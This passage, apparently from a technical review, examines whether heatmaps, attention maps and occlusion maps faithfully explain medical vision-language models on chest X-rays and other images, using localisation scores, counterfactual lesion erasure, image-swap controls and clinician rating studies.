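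The audit measures image use partly by the share of the occlusion map's mass that falls inside the radiologist's box, which was 0.005 for LLaVA-RAD. This measure is doubtful because a model that relied on a metal letter in the corner of the image would also score near zero, even though its answers depended entirely on the image. Comparing answers with and without the image gives much better evidence, and it also indicates that LLaVA-RAD makes little use of the image.

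CheXagent doesn't expose its attention to the image, so Sadanandan and Behzadan tested its decisions directly. They covered either the radiologist's box or a random region of the same size and compared how much the margin fell. On VinDr-CXR, greying out the radiologist's box lowered the margin by 0.568 more than greying out the random region did. When they blurred the regions instead, the difference was 0.692. On PadChest the difference was only 0.038, with a confidence interval from −0.025 to 0.100.

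The same model therefore detectably used the marked region on one dataset but not on the other. The researchers attribute the difference to how closely each dataset's annotation style matches what the model learned, and they describe VinDr-CXR as similar to the training data. A good result on one collection of X-rays may not hold at another hospital. The test also didn't involve any heatmaps from CheXagent, so it isn't evidence of whether they are reliable.

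### Do the classifiers really pass?

If every VLM fails a test, the test itself may be broken. Laboratories check for this with a positive control, a sample known to contain the substance the test should detect. The two classifiers are the positive controls in this audit. Sadanandan and Behzadan report that both beat the shuffled control on every outline measure with $p < 10^{-4}$, and conclude that the VLMs' failure lies in their heatmaps and not in the measurements.

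The table compares one of the classifiers with MedGemma's raw and gradient-weighted attention. The last row reports the insertion test. Its classifier is the DenseNet, and its VLM figure is the limit for all five VLMs tested.

| Measure | VLM heatmaps | Classifier with Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 44–51% | 37.5% |
| Hit rate, lead over shuffled control | 17.1 points | 12.5 points |
| Share of heat inside the outline | 0.214 | 0.209 |
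| Average precision over pixels | 0.279 | 0.306 |
| Average precision, lead over shuffled control | 0.107 | 0.074 |
| Insertion area, difference from a random order | at most 0.024 | 0.024 |

The classifier is ahead only on average precision, where its lead over the control is smaller than MedGemma's. It also stays below the 22% limit that the audit cites as a weakness of the VLMs. According to the caption of the audit's results table, both classifiers lead the control by more than the VLMs do, but these figures contradict that for at least one classifier.

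The comparison somewhat favours MedGemma, because its column draws on several versions and two heatmap methods. The classifier easily beats the original MedGemma's raw attention, all the rollout maps, and the raw attention of LLaVA-RAD and Qwen3-VL. So the numbers can be used to tell good heatmaps from bad ones, but not to tell classifiers from VLMs.

The significance level doesn't separate the classifiers from MedGemma either. With 643 cases, even a modest gap will be highly significant, and $p < 10^{-4}$ shows only that the gap isn't luck. MedGemma's best heatmaps passed the same kind of test on eight of the ten findings, and the other two findings had only eight cases and one case. Beating a shuffled map should count as a pass for MedGemma if it counts as one for the classifiers.

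The insertion result is just as weak. The DenseNet's heatmap scored 0.690, compared with 0.666 for a random order. That lead of 0.024 is statistically reliable but much smaller than the 0.132 by which Grad-CAM beat a random order in the breast MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues. The VLMs' scores differed from those of a random order by at most 0.024 in either direction, so some may have matched the DenseNet's lead and others may have done worse than a random order.

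The audit's main claim depends on the occlusion test, but that test has no positive control. Its results include no classifier, although one figure caption states that the classifiers pass all three tests. A simple way to add a control would be to make an occlusion map for the DenseNet and correlate it with the Grad-CAM map. A correlation of 0.5 would show that the test can recognise a faithful heatmap. If the correlation were 0.05, MedGemma's values would be much weaker evidence against its heatmaps.

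Grad-CAM on a chest X-ray classifier is also an odd choice as an example of a heatmap method known to work. Its hit rate of 37.5% is close to the 0.376 that Wienholt and colleagues measured, and less than half the radiologists' 0.814. The shuffled control's hit rate is 12.5 points lower, at 25%, so two thirds of Grad-CAM's hits would have happened anyway. The classifiers also differ from the VLMs in architecture, training and heatmap method, so a difference in scores wouldn't show which of these was responsible.

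Liu and colleagues tested the attention of eight medical VLMs on about 28,000 combinations of a medical image, a box and a question. As a cleaner control, they tested the same models on everyday photographs with questions produced in the same way. The attention matched the boxes better on the photographs in every model. This shows that these attention maps can highlight the object in question and that the scoring method can detect when they do. It doesn't show that the attention is faithful on either kind of image, because the study compared it only with boxes.

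The audit therefore supports its practical conclusion, that nobody should trust these heatmaps without testing them, better than it supports the contrast in its abstract. Raw attention from the original MedGemma failed both PadChest tests. Gradient-weighted attention locates findings about as well as a classifier's Grad-CAM, but on MedGemma it too failed to track the occlusion map. It is unknown whether Grad-CAM would do any better there.

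### How good is the occlusion map itself?

The third test uses the occlusion map as the ground truth, but hiding single patches has the weaknesses described earlier. A grey square on dark lung can look like a small opacity, so covering healthy tissue may push the answer towards "yes". Sadanandan and Behzadan acknowledge that the choice of grey fill could affect the results. They also tried blur for CheXagent, which strengthened the effect, but that check used boxes on one model, so it doesn't show how the fill affects the results for MedGemma's 256 patches.

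Occlusion maps can be wrong when patches are too large or too small for the finding. On an X-ray that covers 40 centimetres, each patch of a 16 × 16 grid is 2.5 centimetres wide, which is larger than many nodules. The researchers used an 8 × 8 grid for Qwen3-VL to save memory, so its patches are 5 centimetres wide. A large effusion covers many patches, so the map can be nearly flat over the region that decides the answer.

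The RISE results also point to a possible problem with the occlusion maps. On a model that depends on particular regions, the two methods should produce similar maps, but for MedGemma the maps were unrelated ($\rho$ of about 0.01), even with 1,500 masks per image. The researchers' explanation is that the models barely respond to random masking. But if hiding many patches at once barely matters, hiding a single patch probably has little effect too, and the ranking of patches by effect may be largely accidental.

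An unreliable reference limits every correlation with it. If two occlusion maps of the same X-ray, one with grey fill and one with blur, correlate at $r$, then a standard formula from measurement theory puts the correlation that a perfect heatmap can be expected to reach at about

$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{r}$$

With $r = 0.25$, a perfect heatmap would reach only 0.5. Anyone repeating the audit should make two such maps for a sample of images and report $r$ first. The occlusion map does contain some signal, since for MedGemma it put significantly more of its mass in the radiologists' boxes than attention did. That is a reason to prefer it to attention, though a share of 15% to 18% is still low.

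Some of the heatmaps probably explain wrong answers. On the much larger set of PadChest questions in *PSF-Med*, the original MedGemma-4B was right 59.0% of the time, the targeted version 82.1% and the full version 40.0%. If a model missed a finding, its answer would not be based on it, so a faithful heatmap would show low values there. Separating correct from incorrect answers would make the box test easier to interpret.

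Another limit is that even the sweep over nine groups of layers averaged attention over heads, so it could have missed a few informative heads. The sweep does make it unlikely that a better choice of layers would have overturned the PadChest result.

None of the audited VLMs has more than eight billion parameters. Larger models may use the image better, although MedGemma-27B gave the same answer without the image more often than the 4B version did. Users of commercial models usually can't see the attention. *Beyond Diagnosis* works around this by laying a grid over CheXlocalize images and asking GPT-4, GPT-5 and MedGemma for the coordinates of each finding. This tests whether a model can state where the disease is, but a model can name the right square without having relied on it for the diagnosis.

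### Better heatmaps in 2026

Several papers published in 2026 report better heatmaps, though not all of them concern the models in the audit. *MATEX* had the best scores among the compared methods on two of three perturbation measures for images, but it was tested on CLIP, which doesn't write answers. Its text-derived prior may also highlight the wrong lung. The paper defines "right apex" as the upper right of the picture, which is where a normally displayed chest X-ray shows the patient's left lung, assuming the coordinates run from left to right as usual.

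*MEDIC-AD* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trains a generative VLM on lesion masks to draw its own heatmap. This can improve localisation, but the heatmap is a second output alongside the answer and needs the same faithfulness tests as any other heatmap. Xiong and colleagues stay closer to the audit's approach by covering whole anatomical regions instead of square patches, and report better results than earlier methods on a benchmark of edited X-rays. Covering a whole lung or heart is less likely to leave duplicate evidence visible than covering a single patch, but it produces a coarser map.

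Liu and colleagues report the most direct evidence against the audit's pessimistic conclusions about attention. They averaged the maps from the 20 heads that had done best on photographs, then blocked the question's access to the patches in the weaker half of the averaged map at layer 16 of the medical model HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B. Without retraining, the model's average accuracy rose from 65.3% to 68.4% on four sets of medical questions, and from 71.3% to 74.4% on a larger collection covering eight types of imaging. Accuracy should have fallen if the map had marked the wrong patches.

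This is better evidence than a match with boxes, because it ties the map to the model's answers. The number of heads also made some difference. On PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images, accuracy was 60.7% without the method, 64.9% with the single best head and 67.6% with 20 heads. But the amount of the image that the researchers blocked made almost no difference. Accuracy on each of the four sets stayed within one percentage point whether they discarded 30% or 90% of the map. If the map picked out the evidence precisely, such a large change would probably matter more. Perhaps the model benefits from receiving less image information at that layer, whichever patches are blocked. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen patches would test this.

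## Counterfactual edits: establishing what the model used before judging the heatmap

A radiologist's box shows where the disease is, but the model may have used another part of the image. Occlusion maps show how the model's answer changes when parts of the image are covered, but a grey or black patch can change the answer just by looking odd. A counterfactual edit avoids much of this problem by changing one thing in the image realistically and leaving the rest as it was.

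Suppose a model answers "yes" when asked whether an X-ray shows a nodule. An image editor then replaces the nodule with ordinary lung tissue, and the answer changes to "no". If a similar edit elsewhere in the lung leaves the answer at "yes", the model needed the nodule, and a heatmap that assigns it low importance has missed evidence the model used. Unlike the localisation test, the edit shows that a specific region matters to this model on this image.

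### Keeping the cases where the boxed region matters

Xiong and colleagues used such edits to build a benchmark called MedGround-Bench. They turned 6,170 boxed findings from ImaGenome, VinDr-CXR and PadChest-GR into questions of the form "Is there evidence of [finding] in the image?" They put these to six open models, two each from the Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and MedGemma families. Each model answered once with a bare yes or no and once after reasoning step by step. A question then had to pass three steps, separately for each model and each way of answering:

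1. The model answers correctly. Every question is about a finding that is present, so the correct answer is "yes".
2. RadEdit, a generative model that edits chest X-rays, repaints the boxed region with the instruction "No [finding]". The model's answer must change.
3. RadEdit repaints everything outside the box instead, once with the same instruction and once with "No abnormality". The answer must stay the same both times.

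The second step checks that the model needed the region. The third excludes answers that change after any edit at all.

The benchmark contains 3,940 samples, 1,880 with direct answers and 2,060 with reasoning. With six models and two ways of answering, there were 74,040 chances to pass, and about 5% were successful. The models answered about half of the direct questions correctly, but only about a tenth of those correct answers also passed the other two steps.

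Some correct answers may survive by chance. If each edit independently flipped the answer with probability $p$, a correct answer would survive with probability $p(1-p)^2$, which is about 10% for $p = 0.14$ and never exceeds 15%. On ImaGenome, 34% of MedGemma-4B's correct direct answers survived, far more than such random flips could produce. For the smaller Gemma 3 model, the share was only 3.5%, so it is much less certain that its few survivors reflect more than chance. Counting how often the background edit alone flips an answer would give an estimate of $p$.

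### Most heatmaps lose to a box around the whole image

Xiong and colleagues scored 11 existing methods against the boxes of the surviving samples. They kept roughly the hottest tenth of each heatmap and drew boxes around the connected areas. The table gives IoU and then precision for the direct answers, both in per cent.

| Method | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 / 39.3 | 7.7 / 7.7 | 22.7 / 22.7 |
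| Regions named by the model, outlined by MedSAM | 37.6 / 46.6 | 8.3 / 9.1 | 21.8 / 23.2 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.5 / 44.8 | 8.5 / 12.0 | 20.3 / 26.0 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 30.5 / 44.4 | 7.4 / 9.4 | 18.3 / 25.9 |
| Occlusion | 22.2 / 60.3 | 13.6 / 22.1 | 20.6 / 44.0 |
| RISE | 19.2 / 50.4 | 10.1 / 14.2 | 16.8 / 33.8 |
| Best single attention head | 15.9 / 48.2 | 6.9 / 11.1 | 14.3 / 31.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.7 / 46.4 | 9.4 / 15.1 | 13.1 / 33.9 |
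| Coordinates stated by the model | 8.2 / 15.2 | 2.5 / 3.2 | 7.6 / 13.0 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 5.7 / 22.6 | 1.9 / 3.4 | 4.1 / 11.8 |
| Attention rollout | 2.7 / 12.7 | 0.7 / 1.6 | 2.8 / 9.3 |
| MedFocus (their own method) | 54.3 / 64.7 | 14.9 / 16.0 | 33.0 / 41.1 |

MedSAM is a model that outlines structures in medical images, and layer-wise relevance propagation passes the score backwards through the network by fixed rules.

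Gradient-weighted attention has a recall of 99.9% to 100%, and its IoU equals its precision. Both results follow if the marked area $A$ always contains the reference region $G$. The overlap is then $G$ and the union is $A$, so IoU and precision both equal $|G|/|A|$. The method behaves almost exactly like a box around the whole image, so its row can serve as a control that contains no information about the patient or the model.

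None of the other ten existing methods has a higher IoU than this control on ImaGenome or PadChest-GR. On VinDr-CXR, where the boxes are small, five of the ten beat it. The attention head, Grad-CAM++, stated coordinates, relevance propagation and rollout don't.

The result in the table may be unfair to gradient-weighted attention, though, because the fault may lie in how the heatmap was converted to boxes. A map cut down to its hottest tenth should not fill the image, so probably either its values were almost the same everywhere or its hot pixels formed a web that one box then enclosed. In the July 2026 audit, the hottest point of a heatmap of this kind was on the finding in 44% to 51% of cases.

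IoU also penalizes methods with small maps. A map that marks a tenth of the image can reach an IoU of at most about 0.25 against an average ImaGenome box, even if every marked pixel lies inside the box. Precision is fairer to these methods, and the first row gives its chance level. Occlusion's precision is well above chance on all three datasets, and higher than that of MedFocus on VinDr-CXR and PadChest-GR. Rollout's is far below chance on all three, which is consistent with its known problems with models that generate text.

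Xiong and colleagues also tuned the threshold for three methods on 144 separate questions. Averaged over all direct samples, IoU rose to 25.3% for the attention head, 25.8% for occlusion and 26.4% for integrated gradients. Tuning enlarged the marked areas, which brought the methods to about the same score as the whole-image control, a box that ignores the X-ray and averages 26.3% on the same samples.

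### MedFocus and its list of regions

Xiong and colleagues' method, MedFocus, scores whole anatomical regions instead of pixels. It uses 11 regions from ImaGenome, including each lung, the heart and the mediastinum (the space between the lungs).

To find them on a new X-ray, it starts from a normal one whose regions are already outlined. It treats brightness as a mass spread over the image and looks for the cheapest plan $T$ for moving the mass of the normal image into the shape of the patient's:

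$$\min_{T \ge 0}\; \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}T_{ij} + \lambda_1 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(T\mathbf{1}\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}}) + \lambda_2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(T^{\top}\mathbf{1}\,\|\,\mu_{\text{tgt}})$$

$T_{ij}$ is the mass that moves from pixel $i$ of the normal image to pixel $j$ of the patient's, and $C_{ij}$ is the squared distance between the two positions. $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ and $\mu_{\text{tgt}}$ are the two brightness distributions. The last two terms penalize mass appearing or vanishing but still allow it, because disease can add brightness, as when fluid whitens part of a lung. The patient's left lung is taken to be the region where most of the mass from the normal left lung arrives, and MedSAM then refines its outline.

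Next, MedFocus blacks out the box around each region in turn, and around four left-right pairs such as both lungs. Each time, it measures $\Delta$, the fall in the log-probability of the model's original answer. For example, the answer keeps $e^{-1.2}$, or 30%, of its probability if $\Delta$ is 1.2 for the left lung, and 90% if $\Delta$ is 0.1 for the heart. The region with the largest fall becomes the explanation. If the answer keeps at least 75% of its probability whichever region is blacked out, MedFocus marks the whole image.

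MedFocus has the best IoU on all three datasets. It beats the next best method by 15.0 points on ImaGenome, 10.3 on PadChest-GR and 1.2 on VinDr-CXR.

The shared list of regions probably explains some of MedFocus's lead. ImaGenome ties each finding to the anatomical regions it lies in, so on that dataset MedFocus can choose from the listed regions, while the other methods have to outline an area without the list. The lead is largest there and nearly disappears on VinDr-CXR, where radiologists drew boxes around the findings themselves. But PadChest-GR doesn't use the list either, so the 10.3-point lead there must have another cause. It may be that large regions suit the fairly large PadChest-GR boxes.

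An ablation also supports this. When the researchers used Grounding DINO, a general-purpose object detector, to find the regions, the average IoU fell from 37.9% to 27.7%, hardly better than the whole-image control, because the detector's boxes were too broad. The lead therefore depends heavily on well-shaped regions, and less on the step that decides which region mattered.

A box that always covers both lungs would be a useful control. On ImaGenome, the explanation included the left lung in 75% of samples and the right lung in 74%, so a fixed box might come close to MedFocus.

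The evidence that the chosen region matters to the model is better. The original answer's average probability was 0.22 when the researchers blacked out that region, and 0.57 when they blacked out a box of the same size on the opposite side of the image's centre. The gap is large, although part of it is automatic because MedFocus picks the region with the largest of 15 falls in probability.

### What the filter throws away

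The two MedGemma models account for 55% of the direct samples, while one Qwen model has only 30 on VinDr-CXR. The surviving questions also differ between models, so a difference between two models' scores may come from the questions.

The filter disproportionately keeps questions about widespread disease. On ImaGenome, findings that span more than two regions make up 28% of the original questions and 45% of those that pass the filter. If the edit repaints most of both lungs and the answer flips, we learn only that the evidence was somewhere in the lungs, which is an imprecise reference for judging a heatmap. The filter can also drop valid cases when the evidence lies outside the box, and Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that this may happen to cases that depend on the cardiothoracic ratio. Only 35 of the 804 direct samples from ImaGenome have a box that covers the heart.

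More importantly, the filter discards correct answers that came from shortcuts. If a model detects pneumothorax by the chest drain, removing the pneumothorax won't change its answer, so the filter drops the case. The benchmark can therefore test whether a heatmap finds legitimate evidence, but not whether it would expose a shortcut, and exposing shortcuts may be the best reason to have a heatmap.

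### Erasing the lesion and leaving the question alone

In November 2026, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, studied the cases that such a filter would discard. They wanted to know how often a model goes on reporting a lesion that is no longer there. The images came from colonoscopy, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound, MRI and CT, and each had a yes/no question such as "Is there a polyp in this image?" The models saw several kinds of image:

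- the original, with the lesion (219 images)
- an *erased image*, in which an inpainting program had filled the outlined lesion with plausible surroundings
- a *matched control edit*, in which the same program had filled an area of the same shape elsewhere and left the lesion untouched
- an unedited *lesion-free image* of the same imaging type (288 images)

A model could answer that the finding was present or absent, refer the case to a person, or request a better image. The researchers count "absent" and a referral as denying the lesion. The evidence sensitivity gap is

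$$\text{ESG} = \Pr(\text{denied} \mid \text{erased}) - \Pr(\text{denied} \mid \text{control edit})$$

Suppose a model answers "absent" on 60 of 100 images with the lesion erased and on 10 of 100 images with a control edit. Its ESG is 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50, where a perfect score is 1. A model that always answers "absent" scores 1 − 1 = 0. So does a model that answers "absent" whenever it detects an edit, because both sets of images are edited.

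The table shows results for nine commercial models and for MedScope-4B, a small open model that the researchers trained on images edited the same way.

| Model | Lesion images correct | Finding reported on erased images | Finding reported on lesion-free images | ESG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 41.1% | 9.0% | 0.470 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.0% | 48.4% | 16.7% | 0.402 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 51.6% | 26.7% | 0.384 |
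| GPT-6 Sol | 82.9% | 51.6% | 25.7% | 0.342 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.6% | 52.1% | 23.3% | 0.342 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.3% | 53.9% | 23.6% | 0.329 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 88.8% | 58.9% | 30.9% | 0.324 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6% | 58.9% | 27.8% | 0.306 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.8% | 61.6% | 27.8% | 0.269 |
| MedScope-4B | 84.9% | 9.6% | 7.6% | 0.758 |

The commercial models reported the finding on 41.1% to 61.6% of the erased images. Accuracy on images with lesions does not reveal this, because it varies by less than six points among the nine models, and the two most accurate models are among the three with the lowest ESG.

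About half of the questions were generic ("Is there an abnormality?"), and "yes" can be the right answer to those if the image shows another abnormality. In colonoscopy, the nine models reported 52.4% of erased polyps when asked a generic question and 26.9% when the question named polyps. Across all imaging types, they still reported 37.7% to 53.5% of erased findings when the question named the finding.

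### Was the lesion really gone?

A radiologist and a gastroenterologist examined a sample of the images without knowing which ones the researchers had edited. They reported the finding in 16 of the 36 images where the main inpainting program had been used to erase it. They also reported a finding in 5 of 36 lesion-free images, so a few of the 16 may be false alarms, but many erasures evidently left something visible.

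The nine commercial models still reported the erased finding 43.3% of the time on the 20 accepted images (95% confidence interval 31.7% to 56.1%), compared with 64.6% on the 16 rejected images. Imperfect erasure therefore explains some of these continued reports, but probably not most of them. MedScope-4B reported the finding on only one of the 20 accepted images, so a model can give the expected answer on them.

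These interim results come from only twenty images, with one specialist for each imaging type, and more radiologists were still reading when the researchers published them. An earlier round with two trainee physicians gave less clear results. On the ten erased images where neither trainee saw the finding, the models reported it 26% of the time (interval 10% to 42%).

### What a persistent answer means for the heatmap

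Suppose a model reports a polyp in a colonoscopy image both before and after the polyp is erased. A heatmap that highlights the polyp in the original image would look right to a gastroenterologist and do well on a localisation test. But the model gives the same answer without the polyp, and a heatmap that highlights a lesion can't faithfully explain an answer that doesn't depend on that lesion.

That verdict needs two checks, because the lesion may have affected the margin between "yes" and "no" without deciding the answer, and a second polyp may have kept the answer the same after the first was erased. If the margin hardly changes when the tester erases both polyps at once, heat on the lesion is an error.

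### Does the answer depend on the image at all?

Removing the whole image can miss a problem that erasing only the lesion reveals. Gurram and colleagues also showed the nine commercial models a plain grey image with the same question for 183 of the lesion cases. None of the models reported a finding, and all of them asked for a better image. On the erased versions of those same cases, they reported the finding 42.1% to 56.8% of the time. Something in the image other than the intact lesion prompted these answers, such as the organ, the surrounding tissue or a remnant of the lesion.

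The cruder test is revealing for other models, especially those that seem reliable because their answers stay the same when someone rewords the question. In *Consistent but Dangerous*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) sorted chest X-ray questions into four groups by whether the answer stayed the same under every rewording and whether it changed when they removed the image.

| | Answer changes without the image | Answer stays the same without the image |
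|---|---|---|
| Same answer to every rewording | "Ideal" | "Dangerous" |
| Different answers to some rewordings | "Fragile" | "Worst" |

The study tested MedGemma-4B and LLaVA-RAD, which hardly used the image in the audit, along with versions fine-tuned to answer more consistently. Across ten combinations of model and dataset, the "Dangerous" share was larger where rewording changed the answers less often (correlation −0.89).

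Part of that correlation is arithmetic, because only steady answers can count as "Dangerous", so a model with more steady answers can have more "Dangerous" ones. A fairer figure is the share of steady answers that stay the same without the image, which can be calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Answers that change under rewording, PadChest | Steady answers unchanged without the image, PadChest | Same, MIMIC-CXR |
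|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B, original | 81.7% | 49% | 45% |
| MedGemma-4B, targeted fine-tuning | 43.6% | 95% | 73% |
| MedGemma-4B, full fine-tuning | 23.8% | 80% | 82% |
| LLaVA-RAD, original | 1.5% | 100% | 94% |
| LLaVA-RAD, fine-tuned | 25.4% | 60% | 72% |

The finding for MedGemma still holds after the correction. Fine-tuning made the model's answers more consistent, and a much larger share of the consistent answers no longer needed the image. The training rewarded the model for giving the same answer to each rewording, which is easy to do by relying on the text. This outcome isn't inevitable, since the same training had the opposite effect on LLaVA-RAD.

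The label "Dangerous" is too strong for some of these answers. The correct answer to 81% of the PadChest questions is "yes", so a model that says "yes" without an image will usually say it after a proper reading too. In the original MedGemma, the "Dangerous" answers on PadChest were right 96.2% of the time and the "Ideal" ones 6.2%. The MIMIC-CXR results are more informative because "yes" and "no" are about equally common there, though they come from only 98 questions for MedGemma and 78 for LLaVA-RAD. When each X-ray was replaced with those of five random patients, 78% to 97% of the "Dangerous" answers stayed the same, compared with 26% to 77% of the "Ideal" ones.

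*PSF-Med* gives a similar warning about model size. Rewording the question changed MedGemma-27B's answers less often than MedGemma-4B's (9.4% against 18.2% of questions), but so did substituting another patient's X-ray (19.6% against 30.8%).

### Swapping in another patient's X-ray

When an X-ray is swapped for a random one, it is unclear whether the model's answer should change. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* therefore swaps each X-ray twice, once for an X-ray from a patient with the same label for the finding and once for one from a patient with the opposite label. Among the answers that were correct on the original image, the study takes the share that change under the opposite-label swap and subtracts the share that change under the same-label swap. This applies the ESG's logic to the whole image, with the same-label swap as the control.

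Qwen3-VL-32B changed 48.4% of its correct answers when the label changed and 25.7% when the label stayed the same, a difference of 22.7 points. The difference was about 30 points for Gemma-4-26B and MedGemma-1.5-4B, and 41.8 for a simple classifier built on image features. It was only 1.4 points for Mistral-Small-4-119B, whose answers changed about as often when the label stayed the same as when it changed. LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to everything, so its difference was zero. Even the models that clearly used the image kept about half of their correct answers when the opposite answer was correct for the new X-ray. A model given only the question text was right 55.3% of the time, more often than two of the models that also received the images.

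Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, used a harder swap, replacing each image with the most similar one they could find that had a different correct answer. This lowered the accuracy of four models by at most 6.5 points on medical benchmarks, compared with 48 to 61 points on general ones.

The contrast is probably overstated. On four medical question sets, one of the models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 56.5% with the real image and 34.5% with none, so it had little accuracy to lose. The look-alike images may also be too similar. Similarity reached 1.00 in the image pairs the researchers collected for training. Medical question sets often ask several questions about one image, so some of the "different" images could be the same picture paired with the answer to another question.

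### Traces, secondary signs and diffuse disease

Inpainting leaves traces, and a model may react to those instead of the missing lesion. A classifier trained to spot edits distinguished control-edited images from untouched ones with an area under the ROC curve of 0.826. The specialists, who judged both kinds of edit against untouched images, scored 0.64 and 0.68, so a model may detect traces that people miss.

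The ESG cancels one such reaction, answering "absent" whenever an image looks edited, but it doesn't cancel the reverse. If the filled area looks like a lesion to the model, the model will report a finding on both the erased image and the control edit, where the answer is correct because the lesion is still present. The ESG then falls just as it would for a model that ignores the lesion. Applying the same edit to lesion-free images would expose this, since the model should report more findings there too.

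When the models report a polyp that was erased from an image, the error looks more like an ordinary false alarm than a reaction to the editing. Gurram and colleagues took 103 pairs of unedited frames from colonoscopy videos, one frame with a polyp and one without, and asked three of the commercial models whether there was a polyp. The models failed to deny it on 21% to 32% of the polyp-free frames. That is close to the 26.9% of erased polyps that the nine models reported when the question named polyps, although that figure comes from only 24 images.

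Results on the same pairs are evidence against training on edited images as a remedy. MedScope-4B did no better on them than the model it started from. Both models had a gap of 0.243 between polyp-free and polyp frames. In a later test, MedScope-4B also missed all 100 cases of pneumothorax, apparently because it had seen almost no positive examples in training.

**Secondary signs** of a lesion remain after the lesion itself is erased. A brain tumour pushes aside the tissue around it, for example, and a breast mass can cast a shadow on ultrasound. A model that still answers "present" may be reading these signs correctly, which makes the ESG a poor measure of clinical error. This matters much less for judging a heatmap, because the edit still shows that the model did not need the lesion itself to give its answer. A faithful heatmap should then mark the displaced tissue or the shadow, and the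 tester can check this by erasing those as well.

Diffuse disease is the hardest limitation to overcome. Gurram and colleagues excluded 623 diffuse chest X-ray findings and all lesions that filled more than a fifth of the image. When they tested lung changes from COVID-19, even MedScope-4B had an ESG of only 0.05. Filling in a pneumothorax may not remove it either, because radiologists recognise it by a thin line with no lung markings beyond it.

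For an answer such as "no consolidation", there is no lesion to erase. Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models*, test each phrase of a report by disturbing the matching part of the image and rerunning the model, which requires no access to the model's internals. They warn that such local changes may have little effect on true statements about diffuse or absent findings. For these answers, swapping in another patient's X-ray can still show whether the model used the image, but it doesn't provide a region to judge a heatmap against.

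## Judging heatmaps by eye: what studies with clinicians show

A clinician usually judges published heatmaps by looking at some of them and deciding whether they make sense, and most never go through a deletion test or a counterfactual edit. For *Streamlit Application and Deep Learning Model for Brain Metastasis Monitoring*, a neuroradiologist, an oncologist and a neurosurgeon compared heatmaps with the usual signs of tumour growth and shrinkage. The neuroradiologist reported that the heatmaps highlighted the key lesion areas, and the paper presents this as support for the model's reliability.

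Inspecting heatmaps by eye is also a test, so it needs the same scrutiny as the others. Clinicians may like a heatmap but be unable to tell whether it is wrong. Even if they like it and can tell whether it is wrong, they may not diagnose any better.

### What clinicians approve of

In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, Müller-Franzes, Khader and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of heatmap for 3D scans. One was Grad-CAM applied to a 3D convolutional network (a ResNet). The other combined their slice transformer's attention weights over the slices of the scan with those over the patches within each slice. A radiologist with five years of experience rated 150 heatmaps of each kind, 50 from each of three datasets, without knowing which method had produced them.

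| Heatmaps approved, out of 50 | Right slice, Grad-CAM | Right slice, attention | Core of lesion, Grad-CAM | Core of lesion, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast MRI | 23 | 40 | 0 | 26 |
| Chest CT | 14 | 49 | 0 | 28 |
| Knee MRI | 0 | 47 | 0 | 3 |
| All 150 | 37 | 136 | 0 | 57 |

The attention maps clearly look better, but they reached the core of the lesion in only 38% of cases, and almost never in the knee. The blinding was probably weak, because the ResNet's heatmaps typically spread over many slices and would have been easy to recognise. The ResNet also performed worse on knee scans, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.69 against 0.85 for the transformer, so its heatmaps may have missed the tears partly because the network itself missed them.

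In the study by Müller-Franzes and colleagues, the radiologist judged only which areas the heatmap highlighted. This tests localisation, with the radiologist's judgement replacing a drawn outline, so it is limited evidence for their conclusion that the method gives more insight into how the model decides. The deletion test by Poolpol and colleagues is better evidence for attention on this type of model.

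Ratings also followed location in *Anatomy-Grounded Weakly Supervised Prompt Tuning for Chest X-ray Latent Diffusion Models*, where two radiologists gave the heatmaps average scores of 3.27 and 3.22 out of 5. Their scores tended to be higher when there was more contrast between the heat inside and outside the reference box (correlations of 0.60 and 0.54).

Not all clinicians approve of the heatmaps they see. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists reviewed heatmaps for a muscle disease and complained that the highlighted areas were too broad, off target or incomplete. Five said they fully distrusted the model, and the other two leaned toward distrust. Their distrust extended from the heatmaps to the whole system, as the CheXlocalize team feared might happen when a sound model produces a bad heatmap.

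In a larger survey, reported in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026) showed 47 neurosurgeons from 12 countries a still image from pituitary surgery on which software had outlined the anatomy. The surgeons rated five additions to the outlines. The heatmap had the lowest average satisfaction score (3.62), and a map of the model's certainty had the highest (4.18). When the surgeons ranked the displays, the heatmap came fourth of the five and was not significantly ahead of the plain outlines (p = 0.071).

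Several surgeons said that a heatmap shows which parts of an image a model uses, but not the model's confidence in its prediction. Others objected that heatmaps emphasised obvious structures more than the borders between them, where surgery is most dangerous. These complaints are about usefulness, and making heatmaps more faithful to the model wouldn't necessarily resolve them.

### Can clinicians recognise a wrong heatmap?

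A clinician can spot heat in a place that makes no medical sense, but can't tell by looking that a plausible heatmap is unfaithful.

Clinicians can rate a heatmap fairly highly even when it has no connection to a model. For their survey of neurosurgeons, Khan and colleagues drew the heatmap in an image editor instead of producing it with an attribution method, because they wanted opinions on the general idea. The surgeons gave it an average of 3.53 for showing how accurate the model's prediction was, though they had no reason to suspect the drawing and nobody asked them to check it.

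Physicians can miss even changes in the X-ray itself, as the two readers in the study by Zhang and colleagues did. None of these studies asked clinicians to sort a mixture of heatmaps known to be faithful or unfaithful, which would directly test whether they can tell the difference.

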